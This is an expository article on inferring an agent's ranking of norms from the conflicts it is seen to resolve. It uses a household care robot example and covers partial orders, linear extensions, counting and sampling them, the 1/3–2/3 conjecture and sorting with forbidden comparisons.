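# Priorities left undetermined when some norms are never seen in conflict

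## What can be learned from watching norms conflict?

A *norm* is a rule of conduct that an agent tries to satisfy, such as "do not repeat what people tell you in confidence". People hold many norms at once and can usually satisfy all of them. A *conflict* is a situation in which the agent cannot satisfy all its norms, so its choice shows which one it puts first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* entry recounts an example from Plato's *Republic*. Someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend, who asks for it back when he is no longer in his right mind. The norm of repaying what one owes now conflicts with the norm of protecting people from harm. Socrates thinks that protecting people comes first. An onlooker who sees the borrower keep the weapon learns something about his priorities that years of punctual repayment would not have shown.

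A machine could learn human priorities in the same way, by observing what people do when their norms conflict. But each conflict compares only the norms involved in it. Ten norms already make 45 pairs, and many pairs may never conflict while the machine is observing. Its ranking is then incomplete, and several complete rankings may fit everything it has observed.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, turned the idea into an algorithm. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what happens over time, with operators such as "always", "at some point" and "until". Their learner takes a finite list of these norms and a record of someone's behaviour, and gives each norm a weight, with heavier weights for more important norms. They hope the weights will help an agent "behave appropriately in novel norm conflicts". Scheutz and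 Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, later conceded that the method was feasible only in small domains, but they still defend the use of explicit norms. They argue that a learner that reduces behaviour to a single reward function can represent which action to choose but not that two norms were in conflict.

### Why faultless behaviour leaves the ranking open

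In Kasenberg and Scheutz's setup, a stretch of behaviour has a cost, which is the weighted sum of its violations:

$$\text{cost} = w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 + \dots + w_N V_N$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of norm $i$, and $V_i$ measures how long the behaviour violates that norm, with later moments counting for slightly less. If the behaviour satisfies norm $i$, $V_i$ is zero, and so is $w_i V_i$, however large the weight. If it satisfies every norm, the total of these terms is therefore zero under every possible set of weights. No behaviour can have a total below zero, so this behaviour is optimal under every set of weights, and observing it cannot rule any of them out.

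The point holds even without weights. Two people who rank honesty and confidentiality in opposite orders behave identically as long as nobody asks either of them a direct question about a secret.

When actions can have unintended results, a person may have to choose which of two norms to risk violating, and that choice is informative even if neither is violated. Someone who carries a ladder close past a glass cabinet to keep it away from a sleeping baby reveals a priority even if both come out unharmed. Kasenberg and Scheutz use "conflict" only for situations in which the chance of satisfying every norm is zero, which would exclude this case. For a learner it makes more sense to count it, since no route was safe for both the cabinet and the baby.

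### Complete and incomplete rankings

A *total order* ranks any two norms one above the other. A *partial order* may leave some pairs unranked, but its rankings never form a circle. An unranked pair may mean that the person has no view, though for a learner it more often means that the person's view is unknown. Neither case means that the two norms are tied.

A ranking also needs a rule for using it. *Lexicographic choice* means choosing by the highest-ranked norm on which the options differ, regardless of the lower-ranked norms. The name comes from dictionaries, where the first letter on which two words differ decides their order. Some agents that learn by trial and error select their actions this way. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a fixed order of selection and a variant that adds a minimum threshold for each item in the order.

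Philosophers have good reasons to doubt that moral norms follow a strict order of priority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. D. Ross objected in 1930 that when keeping a promise conflicts with preventing harm, neither norm should always take priority, because sometimes the harm is slight and the promise important. A strict order also doesn't help when a norm conflicts with itself. In *Sophie's Choice*, a mother can save either of her two children only by condemning the other.

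Weights can partly accommodate Ross's view, because a long violation of a minor norm can outweigh a short violation of a major one. In a companion paper, *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz simulate a vacuum-cleaning robot. Its norm against letting itself be damaged has weight 200, and its norm against talking to people who are speaking has weight 5. The robot incurs a penalty equal to a norm's weight for each time step of violation, and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. The penalty for an interruption that never ended would total 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, which is more than the penalty for one step of damage. Under lexicographic choice, with damage ranked higher, no amount of interrupting could outweigh that step of damage.

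A strict order is still the convenient case to study because it is the easiest to learn. One observed conflict between two norms shows which always takes priority, whereas with weights one choice shows only that a certain amount of one violation was worse than a certain amount of another. Any pair left undetermined under strict orders is also undetermined under weights, since weights that differ enough in size can reproduce any strict order on the observed cases.

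### A household robot with five norms

Suppose that a household robot has these norms:

- H: prevent injury
- T: tell the truth
- P: keep confidences
- O: obey the user
- D: do not damage property

The robot will take over from a human carer who looks after an elderly woman, the user. The carer ranks the five norms in a total order and chooses lexicographically. The robot does not know this order, but over several months of watching him work, it observes four conflicts.

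**H over T.** A drunk visitor asks the carer where his car keys are. The carer knows they are in the kitchen drawer but says he has not seen them. Refusing to answer would only have sent the visitor looking.

**T over O.** The user tells her carer to phone her insurer and say that the kitchen pipe began to leak last week. The carer saw it leaking in the spring, so he declines to say that.

**P over O.** The user's daughter has told the carer in confidence that she is applying for a job abroad. The user orders him to repeat what her daughter said, and he openly refuses.

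**H over D.** The user has collapsed behind a locked bathroom door, and the carer breaks the door down.

Only two of the five norms bear on the choice in each scene, so each choice shows which of the two takes priority. Five norms make ten pairs, and six of them never came into conflict: H and P, H and O, T and P, T and D, P and D, O and D. Eleven of the 120 possible total orders fit the four choices.

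### Why a pair might never conflict

The robot's record has no entry for any of the six missing pairs, so it doesn't show why each pair is missing. Perhaps the two norms cannot conflict, or they can but never did in this household, or the carer saw the dilemma coming and avoided it.

Perhaps T and D cannot conflict. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, call the acts to which a norm applies its grounds of application. On their account, two norms conflict only where these grounds overlap and the norms give inconsistent verdicts on the overlap. The grounds may be identical, one may contain the other, or they may overlap in part. They also show that some apparent conflicts are not real. For example, "You must cook on Monday" and "helping to cook in the morning is optional" are compatible, because any way of cooking fulfils the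 duty. A truthful answer does not itself break anything, so T and D seem to share no acts. Duties that share no acts can still compete for the robot's time, but T and D do not, because refraining from damage takes no time.

This depends heavily on how the norms are worded. In Kasenberg and Scheutz, the vacuum robot's norm on injury forbids it to injure people or to allow injury. If D had a similar clause about allowing damage, T and D could easily conflict, for example when an angry man with a hammer asks the robot which parked car belongs to the user.

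Whether two norms conflict also depends on what the robot can do. In one of the vacuum robot's simulated scenes, there is broken glass on the floor and the robot cannot warn anyone, so the norm against interrupting conversations cannot conflict with preventing injury. In another scene, the robot can speak and the person in danger is on the telephone. The two norms now conflict, and the robot interrupts the call.

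Engineers can look for such clashes before a robot goes into use. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) defines two rules as conflicting if no implementation of the agent could always obey both. One rule for its home-care robot requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids it to call for some minutes after a user who has fallen refuses help. The rules clash only if the user falls and refuses help, and the alarm then sounds before the ban ends. A robot could watch a home for years without seeing that sequence. A model checker, a program that searches possible sequences of events, can find it from the rules alone. If the checker finds no conflict, that is good evidence that the two rules cannot conflict, provided the model includes every relevant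 event and ability. Norms as broad as H and T would first need to be translated into specific triggers and responses, and the result would apply to the translation.

It would be a mistake to rely on a weaker notion of compatibility that philosophers sometimes use, Ruth Marcus's proposal that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a defence attorney, who must keep her client's disclosures confidential and must also be candid with the court, which includes reporting a client's perjury. These duties never conflict in a world without perjury, but that doesn't help an attorney whose client has just lied under oath. The two duties closely resemble P and T. An apprentice who had seen only honest clients would know both duties well but have no evidence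 about which takes priority, because the setting, rather than anything about the duties themselves, had prevented a conflict.

Avoidance is harder to spot because it can look as if no conflict arose. Suppose the user has told the carer to stay in the room, and the user's son is about to ask the carer outright whether his sister is moving abroad. Refusing to answer would give her away, so the carer walks out before the son can ask. The carer has violated O to avoid choosing between T and P, and under lexicographic choice he would do that only if O ranks below both. This confirms two rankings the robot already had, T over O and P over O, but doesn't show whether T ranks above P.

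Careful people probably avoid many dilemmas through foresight, including those of their own making. Some philosophers single out self-imposed dilemmas, such as when someone makes two promises knowing that he cannot keep both. A conscientious carer does not make the second promise, so a robot that learns by watching him never finds out which one he would have broken. If the robot learns his norms but not his foresight, it will face dilemmas that he never had to resolve.

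### When the gap matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether this sort of ignorance does any harm. They study reward functions, numerical scores that a learner infers from behaviour or from comparisons, and they start from the fact that several reward functions can fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited. Write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ for the result of using $R$ in some application. The ambiguity is harmless for that application if, for all $R_1$ and $R_2$,

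$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

The test is whether the application gives the same result for any two candidates that the data cannot distinguish. It also applies to rankings. If T and D cannot conflict, two rankings that differ only on T and D lead to the same conduct in every situation, so the robot does not need to know which is right.

If the setting or the carer's caution has kept two norms from conflicting, a system that passes the test now may fail it later. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that tracks a patient's vital signs outdoors and follows the patient's consent settings. The two norms don't conflict until a new consent profile arrives during outdoor monitoring. Continuing would then breach the new consent and stopping would defeat the monitoring goal, so the controller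 gets stuck.

For reward functions in general, a change in circumstances can have drastic effects. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers training data that cannot reveal how an action's expected reward divides among its possible outcomes. If the consequences of some actions then change, a reward function that was indistinguishable from the true one in training can assign any values at all to those actions. A robot with a fixed list of norms has less room for error. It can be wrong only about their order, and only on the pairs that its observations left open, though it can have any one of those pairs exactly backwards.

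A *first-time dilemma* is a conflict between norms that never conflicted in the data the system learned from. Suppose the carer has retired and the robot has taken over. The user's grandson tells the robot in confidence that he has stopped taking his epilepsy tablets. The next morning his grandmother, who doesn't know this, is about to send him up a ladder, and he ignores the robot's advice to stay on the ground. The robot would have to break his confidence to prevent an injury. It never saw the carer choose between H and P, and the carer's four choices are consistent with ranking either one first.

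## Which priority orders fit the observed conflicts?

The robot can test each total order against the four scenes to find which ones the carer might hold. Because the carer chooses lexicographically, a total order fits the car-keys scene if and only if it places H above T, and it fits all four scenes if and only if it contains all four observed rankings.

Here $>$ means "ranks above". The robot observed H > T, T > O, P > O and H > D. The first two imply H > O, so the *observed relation* consists of these five rankings. It cannot contain a cycle because all five rankings come from the carer's single total order. A *linear extension* of a partial order is a total order that keeps all of its rankings. The total orders that fit the carer's choices are exactly the linear extensions of the observed relation. The same argument works for any number of norms if the observations contain no errors and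 each conflict involves only two norms. Conflicts among three or more norms can give information that no partial order expresses.

Economists find the same structure when they infer preferences from choices. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, considers someone who chooses from the same options before and after a prompt to think harder about one kind of consequence, such as long-run welfare. Ertemel assumes the person reverses a choice only in favour of an option with better consequences of that kind. Some of the original pairwise rankings must then survive, and the complete rankings the person may hold afterwards are exactly the linear extensions of the surviving ones.

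### Why an unranked pair can go either way

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order, even one on an infinite set, has a linear extension. So if a partial order leaves $a$ and $b$ unranked, some linear extension places $a$ above $b$ and another places $b$ above $a$.

Adding $a > b$ to the partial order would create a cycle only if $b$ already ranked above $a$, but the partial order leaves the two unranked. The enlarged relation, together with the rankings that follow by transitivity, is therefore a partial order, and by Szpilrajn's theorem it has a linear extension. The same argument works for $b > a$. Ertemel proves the finite case this way and credits it to Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller, who showed in 1941 that a partial order contains exactly the rankings on which all its linear extensions agree.

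A pair is *settled* if every total order that fits the data ranks it the same way, and *open* otherwise. The four pairs the robot observed are settled, and so is H over O. The other five of its ten pairs are open, including H and P, which the robot needs to rank when the grandson is about to climb the ladder. The observed rankings imply that H is above T, D and O, but not that it is above P, so the robot could add P > H without contradicting anything it saw the carer do.

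The robot can order any one of the five open pairs either way, but it cannot order all five independently. Two possible orders for each pair give 32 combinations, and most of these contain a cycle, such as P over T, T over D and D over P.

### The eleven orders

The combinations without a circle correspond to these 11 total orders, from the highest norm to the lowest:

| Order of H, P and T | Fitting total orders |
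|---|---|
| P, H, T | PHDTO, PHTDO, PHTOD |
| H, P, T | HDPTO, HPDTO, HPTDO, HPTOD |
| H, T, P | HDTPO, HTDPO, HTPDO, HTPOD |

O always comes below H, P and T, and D can go anywhere below H. Two of the orders, PHTOD and HDTPO, rank every open pair in opposite ways. Robots following each of them would both match the carer in all four scenes but act differently in every new dilemma that his choices left open. For example, the robot following PHTOD would keep the grandson's secret, while the one following HDTPO would reveal it.

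The orders do not divide evenly on the open pairs:

| Open pair | Orders for | Orders against |
|---|---|---|
| H over P | 8 | 3 |
| P over T | 7 | 4 |
| T over D | 7 | 4 |
| P over D | 8 | 3 |
| D over O | 8 | 3 |

If each of the 120 total orders was equally likely before the robot saw anything, there is a 73% chance that the carer puts preventing injury (H) above keeping confidences (P). The figure depends on that assumption because the robot never saw H conflict with P. H is favoured because the carer put it above two other norms directly, and P above only one, so there are more ways to complete the ranking with H above P.

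Suppose the robot also sees the carer leave lunch to burn while he helps the user up after a fall, so that H outranks a sixth norm, serving meals on time. There are now 52 fitting orders, and H outranks P in 40 of them, or 77%, even though the burnt lunch had nothing to do with confidences. This reasoning is sound if all orders were equally likely at the start, since a norm that outranks many others is probably near the top. Different starting probabilities can make the opposite ranking more likely. In the original set, P outranks H only in the three orders with P at the top. If each of these had been three times as likely at the start as each of the other eight, the odds after the carer's four choices would be 9 to 8 that P outranks H.

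The robot's leanings form the ranking H, P, T, D, O, but leanings don't always form a ranking. With nine or more elements, most linear extensions can place A above B while most place B above C and most place C above A. In *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, Gupta (2026) used a computer to examine every possible shape of a partial order on 14 elements, more than 1.3 trillion in all. About 3.6 in every 10,000 have such a cycle, and the longest cycles involve eight elements. In these cases, a system that filled each open pair by majority would have priorities that contradict one another.

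### Counting and sampling

The number of fitting orders can grow very quickly with the number of norms. A sixth norm that the robot had never seen in conflict could take any of six places in each of the 11 orders, which would make 66 orders. A seventh such norm would make 462. Many orders can fit even if the robot knows a lot. Suppose it has completely ranked ten norms from working in a home and ten others from working in a hospital, but has never seen a norm from one list conflict with a norm from the other. Then 184,756 combined rankings fit.

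A program can count the orders without listing them. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026), which infers partial orders from logs of what AI agents did, gives the classical recursion:

$$L(h) = \sum_{x \in \max(h)} L(h \setminus \{x\})$$

Here $L(h)$ is the number of linear extensions of the partial order $h$, and $x$ runs over the elements that nothing outranks. Only H and P could be the carer's highest norm. If P is highest, then H comes next, T comes above O, and D can go above, between or below T and O, which gives three orders. If H is highest, then T and P can come in either order above O, and D can go in any of four places among those three, which gives eight orders. The total is 11.

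The recursion must handle every set of norms that might remain, and $n$ norms can produce up to $2^n$ such sets, which is about a million for 20 norms and about $10^{15}$ for 50. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2^n* (Oka, 2026) reduces the growth to about $1.791^n$, or roughly $5 \times 10^{12}$ for 50 norms, ignoring slower-growing factors. The method needs memory on the same scale. Oka developed it with help from Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT, then verified the proofs. For computers with less memory, *Faster polynomial-space algorithms for poset problems* (2026) improves on an older method that took about $4^n$ steps.

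All these methods still take exponential time, and any exact method probably will, because counting linear extensions is #P-complete, as Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions there are when a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. A fast method for one #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and few computer scientists believe such a method exists. Oka notes that counting remains #P-complete even for partial orders of height two, in which no element has both something above it and something below it. A robot could face such a case if every norm it saw in conflict either always won or always lost.

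None of this is an obstacle for a household robot with five norms, or even twenty. To find out whether a pair of norms is open, the robot only has to check whether the observed rankings lead from either norm to the other, which requires no counting.

When there are too many orders to count, a program can estimate the splits from a random sample. The older samplers start from any fitting order and repeatedly pick two neighbouring elements, which they may swap if the partial order doesn't rank them. After enough steps, every fitting order (or "linear extension") is about equally likely. Existing proofs show that this takes on the order of $n^3 \log n$ operations for $n$ elements. *Optimal mixing of random-to-random shuffling on linear extensions* (Wang, 2026) proves that a different sampler needs only on the order of $n^2 \log n$ after some preparation.

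That sampler picks two places at random and moves the element in one towards the other by swapping neighbouring elements. If a ranking blocks a swap, the element stays where it is and the sampler moves the element that blocked it instead. Suppose the current order is HTPDO and the sampler picks the first and fourth places. It cannot move H below T, so it leaves H there and moves T past P and then D. The result is HPDTO, another of the 11 orders.

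With 1,000 independent samples, the estimated share of orders that place H above P would usually fall within three percentage points of the true 73%. Sampling can also estimate the total number of orders. The program adds one ranking at a time until a single order remains, each time estimating the share of remaining orders that satisfy the new ranking. If it adds H > P, P > T, T > D and D > O in that sequence, the true shares are 8/11, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/11, so there are 11 orders in total.

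### The 1/3–2/3 conjecture

The more evenly a conflict splits the 11 orders, the more of them the robot is sure to rule out by observing it. If it saw P conflict with T, it could rule out either four or seven orders, but if it saw H conflict with P, it might rule out only three.

The *1/3–2/3 conjecture* is the claim that there is always a fairly even split to be found. In any finite partial order that is not already total, it holds that some pair $x, y$ satisfies

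$$\frac{1}{3} \le \Pr[x > y] \le \frac{2}{3}$$

where the probability is the share of linear extensions that place $x$ above $y$. Sergey Kislitsyn, Michael Fredman and Nathan Linial each proposed it while studying how to sort a list when some comparisons are already known. If it is true, there is always a comparison that rules out at least a third of the remaining orders, whatever the answer.

The robot's partial order satisfies the conjecture. P over T and T over D each hold in 7/11 of the orders, or about 64%. The other three open pairs, at 8/11, fall outside the range, but the conjecture requires only one pair inside it. A smaller example shows that the bounds cannot be tightened. If the only known priority among H, P and T were H over T, the fitting orders would be PHT, HPT and HTP, and both open pairs would split exactly two to one.

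Nobody has proved the conjecture in general. In 1984 Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks proved a version with 3/11 and 8/11 in place of 1/3 and 2/3. Brightwell, Stefan Felsner and William Trotter raised the lower bound in 1995 from about 0.2727 to about 0.2764, where it stayed for more than 30 years. The conjecture fails for some infinite partial orders, for which 0.2764 is the best possible bound, so improving it required a method that works only for finite ones. Aires, Chan and colleagues found such a method in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture* (2026), though it improves the bound by an amount they call "microscopically small". They write that a complete proof in the near future would astonish them.

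More is known about partial orders that contain a large set of elements with no rankings among them. Aires and colleagues prove the conjecture whenever that set is large enough. In *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture*, Aires (2026) proves that the most even split a comparison can make gets arbitrarily close to half and half as the set grows. So if a robot has seen very few conflicts among a great many norms, some comparison would rule out almost half of the orders.

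Gupta verified the conjecture for every partial order with up to 14 elements, which settles the question for short lists of norms. He also verified the stronger Gold Partition Conjecture, which limits how many comparisons it takes to find the true order. If $N$ orders fit and each comparison is chosen well in light of earlier answers, at most $\log_\varphi N$ comparisons are needed, where $\varphi \approx 1.618$ is the golden ratio. For the robot's 11 orders this bound is 4.98, so four comparisons are enough. Three would not be, because three answers can distinguish at most eight orders.

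### When the observations contain errors

So far we have assumed that neither the robot nor the carer makes mistakes. In practice, the carer might act against his own priorities when he is tired, or the robot might misunderstand a scene. If the errors produce a circle, no total order fits. An error that doesn't produce a circle is worse because it can go unnoticed. Suppose the robot misreads the scene with the insurer and records O over T. Its four rankings still contain no circle, so some total orders fit them, but the carer's true order is not among them.

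A learner that allows for errors cannot simply discard every order that conflicts with an observation. It has to give each order a probability. Suppose each observation is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. An order that disagrees with $k$ of $m$ observations then gives the data the probability

$$\varepsilon^k (1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}$$

With four observations and a 10% error rate, an order that disagrees with one of them is a ninth as likely as an order that agrees with all four, if both started out equally likely. All 120 orders remain possible, so no pair is strictly settled any more, and a designer has to decide how much certainty is enough. The original 11 orders together have a probability of about 76%, and H over T, which the robot observed directly, has a probability of about 91%.

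Seeing each of the four conflicts many times would reduce this kind of doubt, because the robot's probability would concentrate on the 11 orders. But the split between H and P would approach 8 to 3 and stay there, however many more times the same conflicts occurred.

Noisy data also make it harder to tell whether a person has a ranking at all. Jiang and Nicholls (2024), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data*, study the order in which bishops appear as witnesses in twelfth-century legal documents. They assume that the bishops' social hierarchy was a partial order and that each list is a linear extension of it, possibly with errors, with larger departures being less likely. Without errors, the best estimate of the hierarchy keeps only the rankings on which all the lists agree. Two bishops who appear in both orders may have had no rank relative to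 each other, which Jiang and Nicholls distinguish from having a ranking that historians do not know.

Suppose the robot saw the carer keep a secret rather than tell the truth on one day and do the reverse on another. The carer might have slipped once, or he might have no fixed ranking of P and T. More scenes like these could help the robot decide between the two explanations.

### When missing comparisons depend on the ranking

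The 8 to 3 split also assumes that the reasons some conflicts are missing are unrelated to the carer's priorities. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, drop that assumption. They model what they call *coarsening*, a process that leaves items out of a complete ranking. In their extreme example, the process keeps a certain item only when it is ranked last, so anyone who sees only the incomplete rankings would conclude that everybody dislikes it.

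Their main, milder assumption is that what goes missing may depend on an item's position in the ranking, but not on which item it is. For example, a carer might work hardest to avoid conflicts between his two most important norms. A robot that watched him would then learn least about the top of his ranking.

Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues calculate the effect for three items when rankings vary from one occasion to the next and an observer sees only the top two items each time. The second-strongest item beats the weakest in 83% of the complete rankings but in only 56% of the observed comparisons, because the observer sees the weakest item only when it has done unusually well. The observed majorities still favor the stronger items in this example, but they greatly understate the difference. There would be no distortion if the observer were equally likely to see any two positions in the ranking.

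A robot that watches one carer with a fixed ranking is safer in that, if it makes no errors, the true order is always among the linear extensions. Every comparison it observes is then correct, however selective the observations are. Selection does change what a missing comparison means.

This matters a great deal for the norm of keeping confidences. The robot can see the carer break a confidence to prevent an injury, but if he keeps it and accepts the risk of injury, the robot may never learn that there was a secret. The gap here depends on the norm itself and not just on its position, so the milder assumption does not cover it. Suppose the robot would notice every conflict between H and P in which H won and none in which P won. Since it has noticed none, it should think P over H more likely than before. If the chance that such a conflict arose during its months in the house was 5/8, whatever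 the carer's ranking, then each of the eight orders with H above P keeps only 3/8 of its weight. The split between H over P and P over H becomes 3 to 3, and if the chance was any higher, the robot should lean towards P.

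## When does transitivity settle a pair that was never observed?

The robot's observations are easier to reason about as a drawing. Write down the five norms and, for each observed conflict, draw an arrow from the norm that won to the norm that lost: H → T, T → O, P → O and H → D. A *chain* is a route that follows one or more arrows in their own direction. H → T → O is a chain, and by transitivity it settles H over O, which the robot never observed. (Whether real people's priorities are always transitive is a separate question.)

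In fact, a pair is settled if and only if a chain leads from one of its norms to the other. If there is a chain, every fitting order keeps its arrows and so places its start above its end. If no chain joins two norms $x$ and $y$ in either direction, Szpilrajn's theorem already implies that they can go either way, but there is also a simple recipe for an order that shows it. Build the order from the top down:

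1. every norm from which a chain leads to $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ and $y$, whichever way round you like
3. all the other norms

We can arrange the norms within the top and bottom groups in any way that respects the arrows, and such an arrangement always exists because the arrows never form a circle. No arrow runs from a lower group to a higher one. If an arrow ends in the top group, a chain leads from its starting norm to $x$ or $y$. The starting norm cannot be $x$ or $y$, because that would mean either a circle or a chain between them, so it is in the top group too. If an arrow ends at $x$ or $y$, its starting norm is in the top group by definition. So the order fits the observations whichever of $x$ and $y$ comes first, and the pair is open.

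For H and P, the top group is empty, and the recipe gives HPTOD and PHTOD, among others. For T and D, the top group contains only H, and the recipe gives HTDPO and HDTPO. The recipe also works for the other three open pairs.

The direction of the arrows matters. T and P both outrank O, but that is no evidence about which of T and P is higher. Similarly, H outranks both T and D, but that doesn't rank T against D. Lu, Ren and colleagues (2020), who study how to sort a list when some comparisons are forbidden, also treat two elements as ranked if and only if a directed path of comparisons joins them.

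### Checking a pair before acting

The *transitive closure* of the arrows is the set of observed rankings together with all the rankings that chains of them imply. Warshall's algorithm computes it using a square table with a row and a column for every norm. The program first enters the observed rankings. It then takes each norm in turn as a possible link, and enters $x$ above $y$ wherever the table has $x$ above the link and the link above $y$. When the link is T, the table has H above T and T above O, so the program enters H above O. With $n$ norms this takes about $n^3$ checks, which is 125 for the robot's five norms and 8,000 for 20 norms. A computer can do the billion checks needed for 1,000 norms in seconds.

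The finished table shows how the norm in each row ranks against the norm in each column:

| | H | P | T | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | – | open | above | above | above |
| **P** | open | – | open | above | open |
| **T** | below | open | – | above | open |
| **O** | below | below | below | – | open |
| **D** | below | open | open | open | – |

Before acting in a conflict between two norms, the robot looks up the pair in the table. If the user orders it to do something that would injure someone, the entry for H and O is "above", so the robot can refuse, and the carer's choices support refusing. When the grandson is about to climb the ladder, the entry for H and P is "open". The lookup takes a single step, so there is always time for it. A robot that acts on a complete ranking should keep the table as well, because the ranking has an answer for every pair but no record of which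 answers the observations support.

The robot can update the table without starting again. If it sees $x$ take priority over $y$, then $x$ and everything above it now rank above $y$ and everything below it. How much the robot learns can depend on which norm takes priority. Seeing the carer put H above P would settle only that pair. Seeing him put P above H would settle three open pairs, because H already ranks above T and D, so P would rank above them too.

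Transitivity also spreads errors. If the robot misreads the scene with the insurer and records O over T, the arrows P → O and O → T form a chain, and the table lists P above T as settled. If the carer also ranks P above T, the table is correct only by chance.

### Adjacent pairs

Two norms are *adjacent* if no other norm lies between them in the true ranking. Transitivity never settles an adjacent pair. Suppose the carer ranks $x$ directly above $y$. Every arrow points down his ranking, so a chain of two or more arrows from $x$ to $y$ would have to pass through a norm between them, and there is none. The only possible chain is the arrow $x$ → $y$ itself, which the robot has only if it saw the two norms conflict.

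Swapping $x$ and $y$ in the carer's ranking doesn't change the order of any other pair, so the swapped ranking predicts the same choice in every conflict except one between $x$ and $y$. The robot can't tell the two rankings apart, however many times it watches the other pairs of norms conflict.

The robot can therefore identify the full ranking if and only if it has observed all $n-1$ adjacent pairs. The order of any adjacent pair it has not observed remains undetermined. Once it has observed them all, the arrows form a path from the highest norm to the lowest through every other norm, and this path contains a chain between any two. Goswami and Jacob (2022), in *On Instance-Optimal Algorithms for a Generalization of Nuts and Bolts*, describe this path as the smallest proof of a sorted order and note that any sorting algorithm has to make every comparison on it.

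Suppose the carer's order is HPTOD, one of the eleven that fit. Four observations would have been enough to identify it: H over P, P over T, T over O and O over D. The robot made four observations, but only T over O was among these. The other three compared norms two or four ranks apart, and transitivity could have supplied them.

So the number of observed pairs can be a very misleading measure of what a system knows. Ten norms make 45 pairs, of which nine are adjacent in the ranking. A robot that observed just those nine could infer the whole ranking by transitivity. If it instead observed only the other 36, 89 orders would still fit, because swapping any adjacent pairs that share no norm would not contradict its observations.

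The robot doesn't know in advance which pairs are adjacent, and it can't safely assume that an open pair isn't adjacent. The recipe above places $x$ and $y$ next to each other, so every open pair is adjacent in at least one fitting order. If that order is the carer's, only a direct observation will settle the pair.

Getting two adjacent norms backwards can be a serious mistake, because norms next to each other in rank can differ greatly in importance. Under lexicographic choice, the higher norm always takes precedence, even over the one just below it. Under weights, the vacuum robot's 200 for damage and 5 for interruptions are adjacent if no other norm has a weight in between.

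### Sorting with forbidden comparisons

The same condition appears in a sorting problem in computer science. Huang, Kannan and Khanna (2011), in *Algorithms for the Generalized Sorting Problem*, asked how to sort $n$ elements with as few comparisons as possible when a program may compare only some of the pairs. They assumed that the program may compare every pair of elements that are adjacent in the sorted order. Kuszmaul and Narayanan (2021) explain in *Stochastic and Worst-Case Generalized Sorting Revisited* that this ensures that making all the allowed comparisons would reveal the order.

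A sorting program chooses its comparisons, but the robot can't choose which conflicts arise. The theory is more useful to an engineer who can stage some conflicts in a simulation, or ask people about them, and wants to know how many are needed. If every pair is allowed, about $n \log n$ comparisons are enough. If some pairs are forbidden, the obvious method is to make every allowed comparison, which can take on the order of $n^2$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Huang and colleagues reduced this to $n^{1.5}$, and Kuszmaul and Narayanan to $\sqrt{mn}$, where $m$ is the number of allowed pairs. The second bound is better when few pairs are allowed but no better when most are. The $n^{1.5}$ bound stood for 15 years until *Generalized Sorting via Four-Cycles* (Behnezhad and Ferrante, 2026) lowered it to about $n^{4/3}$.

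These newer methods make use of the orders that still fit. For each allowed pair that it has not yet compared, the program predicts the direction that most fitting orders share. If a comparison contradicts its prediction, it rules out at least half of the orders. There are $n!$ orders at the start, so this can happen at most $\log_2(n!)$ times, or 21 times for ten norms. Once random checks stop turning up wrong predictions, most of the remaining ones must be right. (Exact majorities take too long to compute for long lists, so the program uses an approximation that still rules out a fixed share of the orders each time.)

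Behnezhad and Ferrante use transitivity to infer the order of other pairs from each wrong prediction. Suppose the program predicts that W and X both rank above Y and Z, but a comparison shows that Y ranks above W. If further comparisons confirm that X ranks above Y and W ranks above Z, the order is X → Y → W → Z, so X ranks above Z without a direct comparison. When most comparisons are allowed, the typical pair belongs to many such groups of four, so one wrong prediction can settle many other pairs.

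The program could also start with someone else's predictions. Lu and colleagues show that about $n \log n + w$ comparisons are then enough, where $w$ is the number of wrong predictions. An engineer who already knew one carer's priorities could use them to predict another's, and would need few extra comparisons if the two mostly agreed.

These savings matter little for a short list of norms. Twenty norms have only 190 pairs, and one constant in Behnezhad and Ferrante's algorithm is $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. The guarantee matters far more, because for norms it would mean that any two adjacent norms can conflict and that someone can arrange to see the result, and nobody can promise that.

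### Without a path through every norm

If the guarantee fails, a program can still find the direction of every allowed pair. Goswami and Jacob call an allowed comparison *implied* if a chain of other allowed comparisons settles it, and *essential* otherwise. Only the essential comparisons need to be made.

Suppose that telling the truth (T) and not damaging property (D) can't conflict, and that all other pairs can. If the carer's order is HPTDO, the robot can never learn that T is above D, but this does no harm because the ranking of those two never affects what it does. However, the robot needs more observations to learn the rest of the order. If it could observe T over D, it could infer P over D from P → T → D, and T over O from T → D → O. Since it can't, it has to observe both directly, so it needs five observations instead of four: H over P, P over T, P over D, T over O and D over O.

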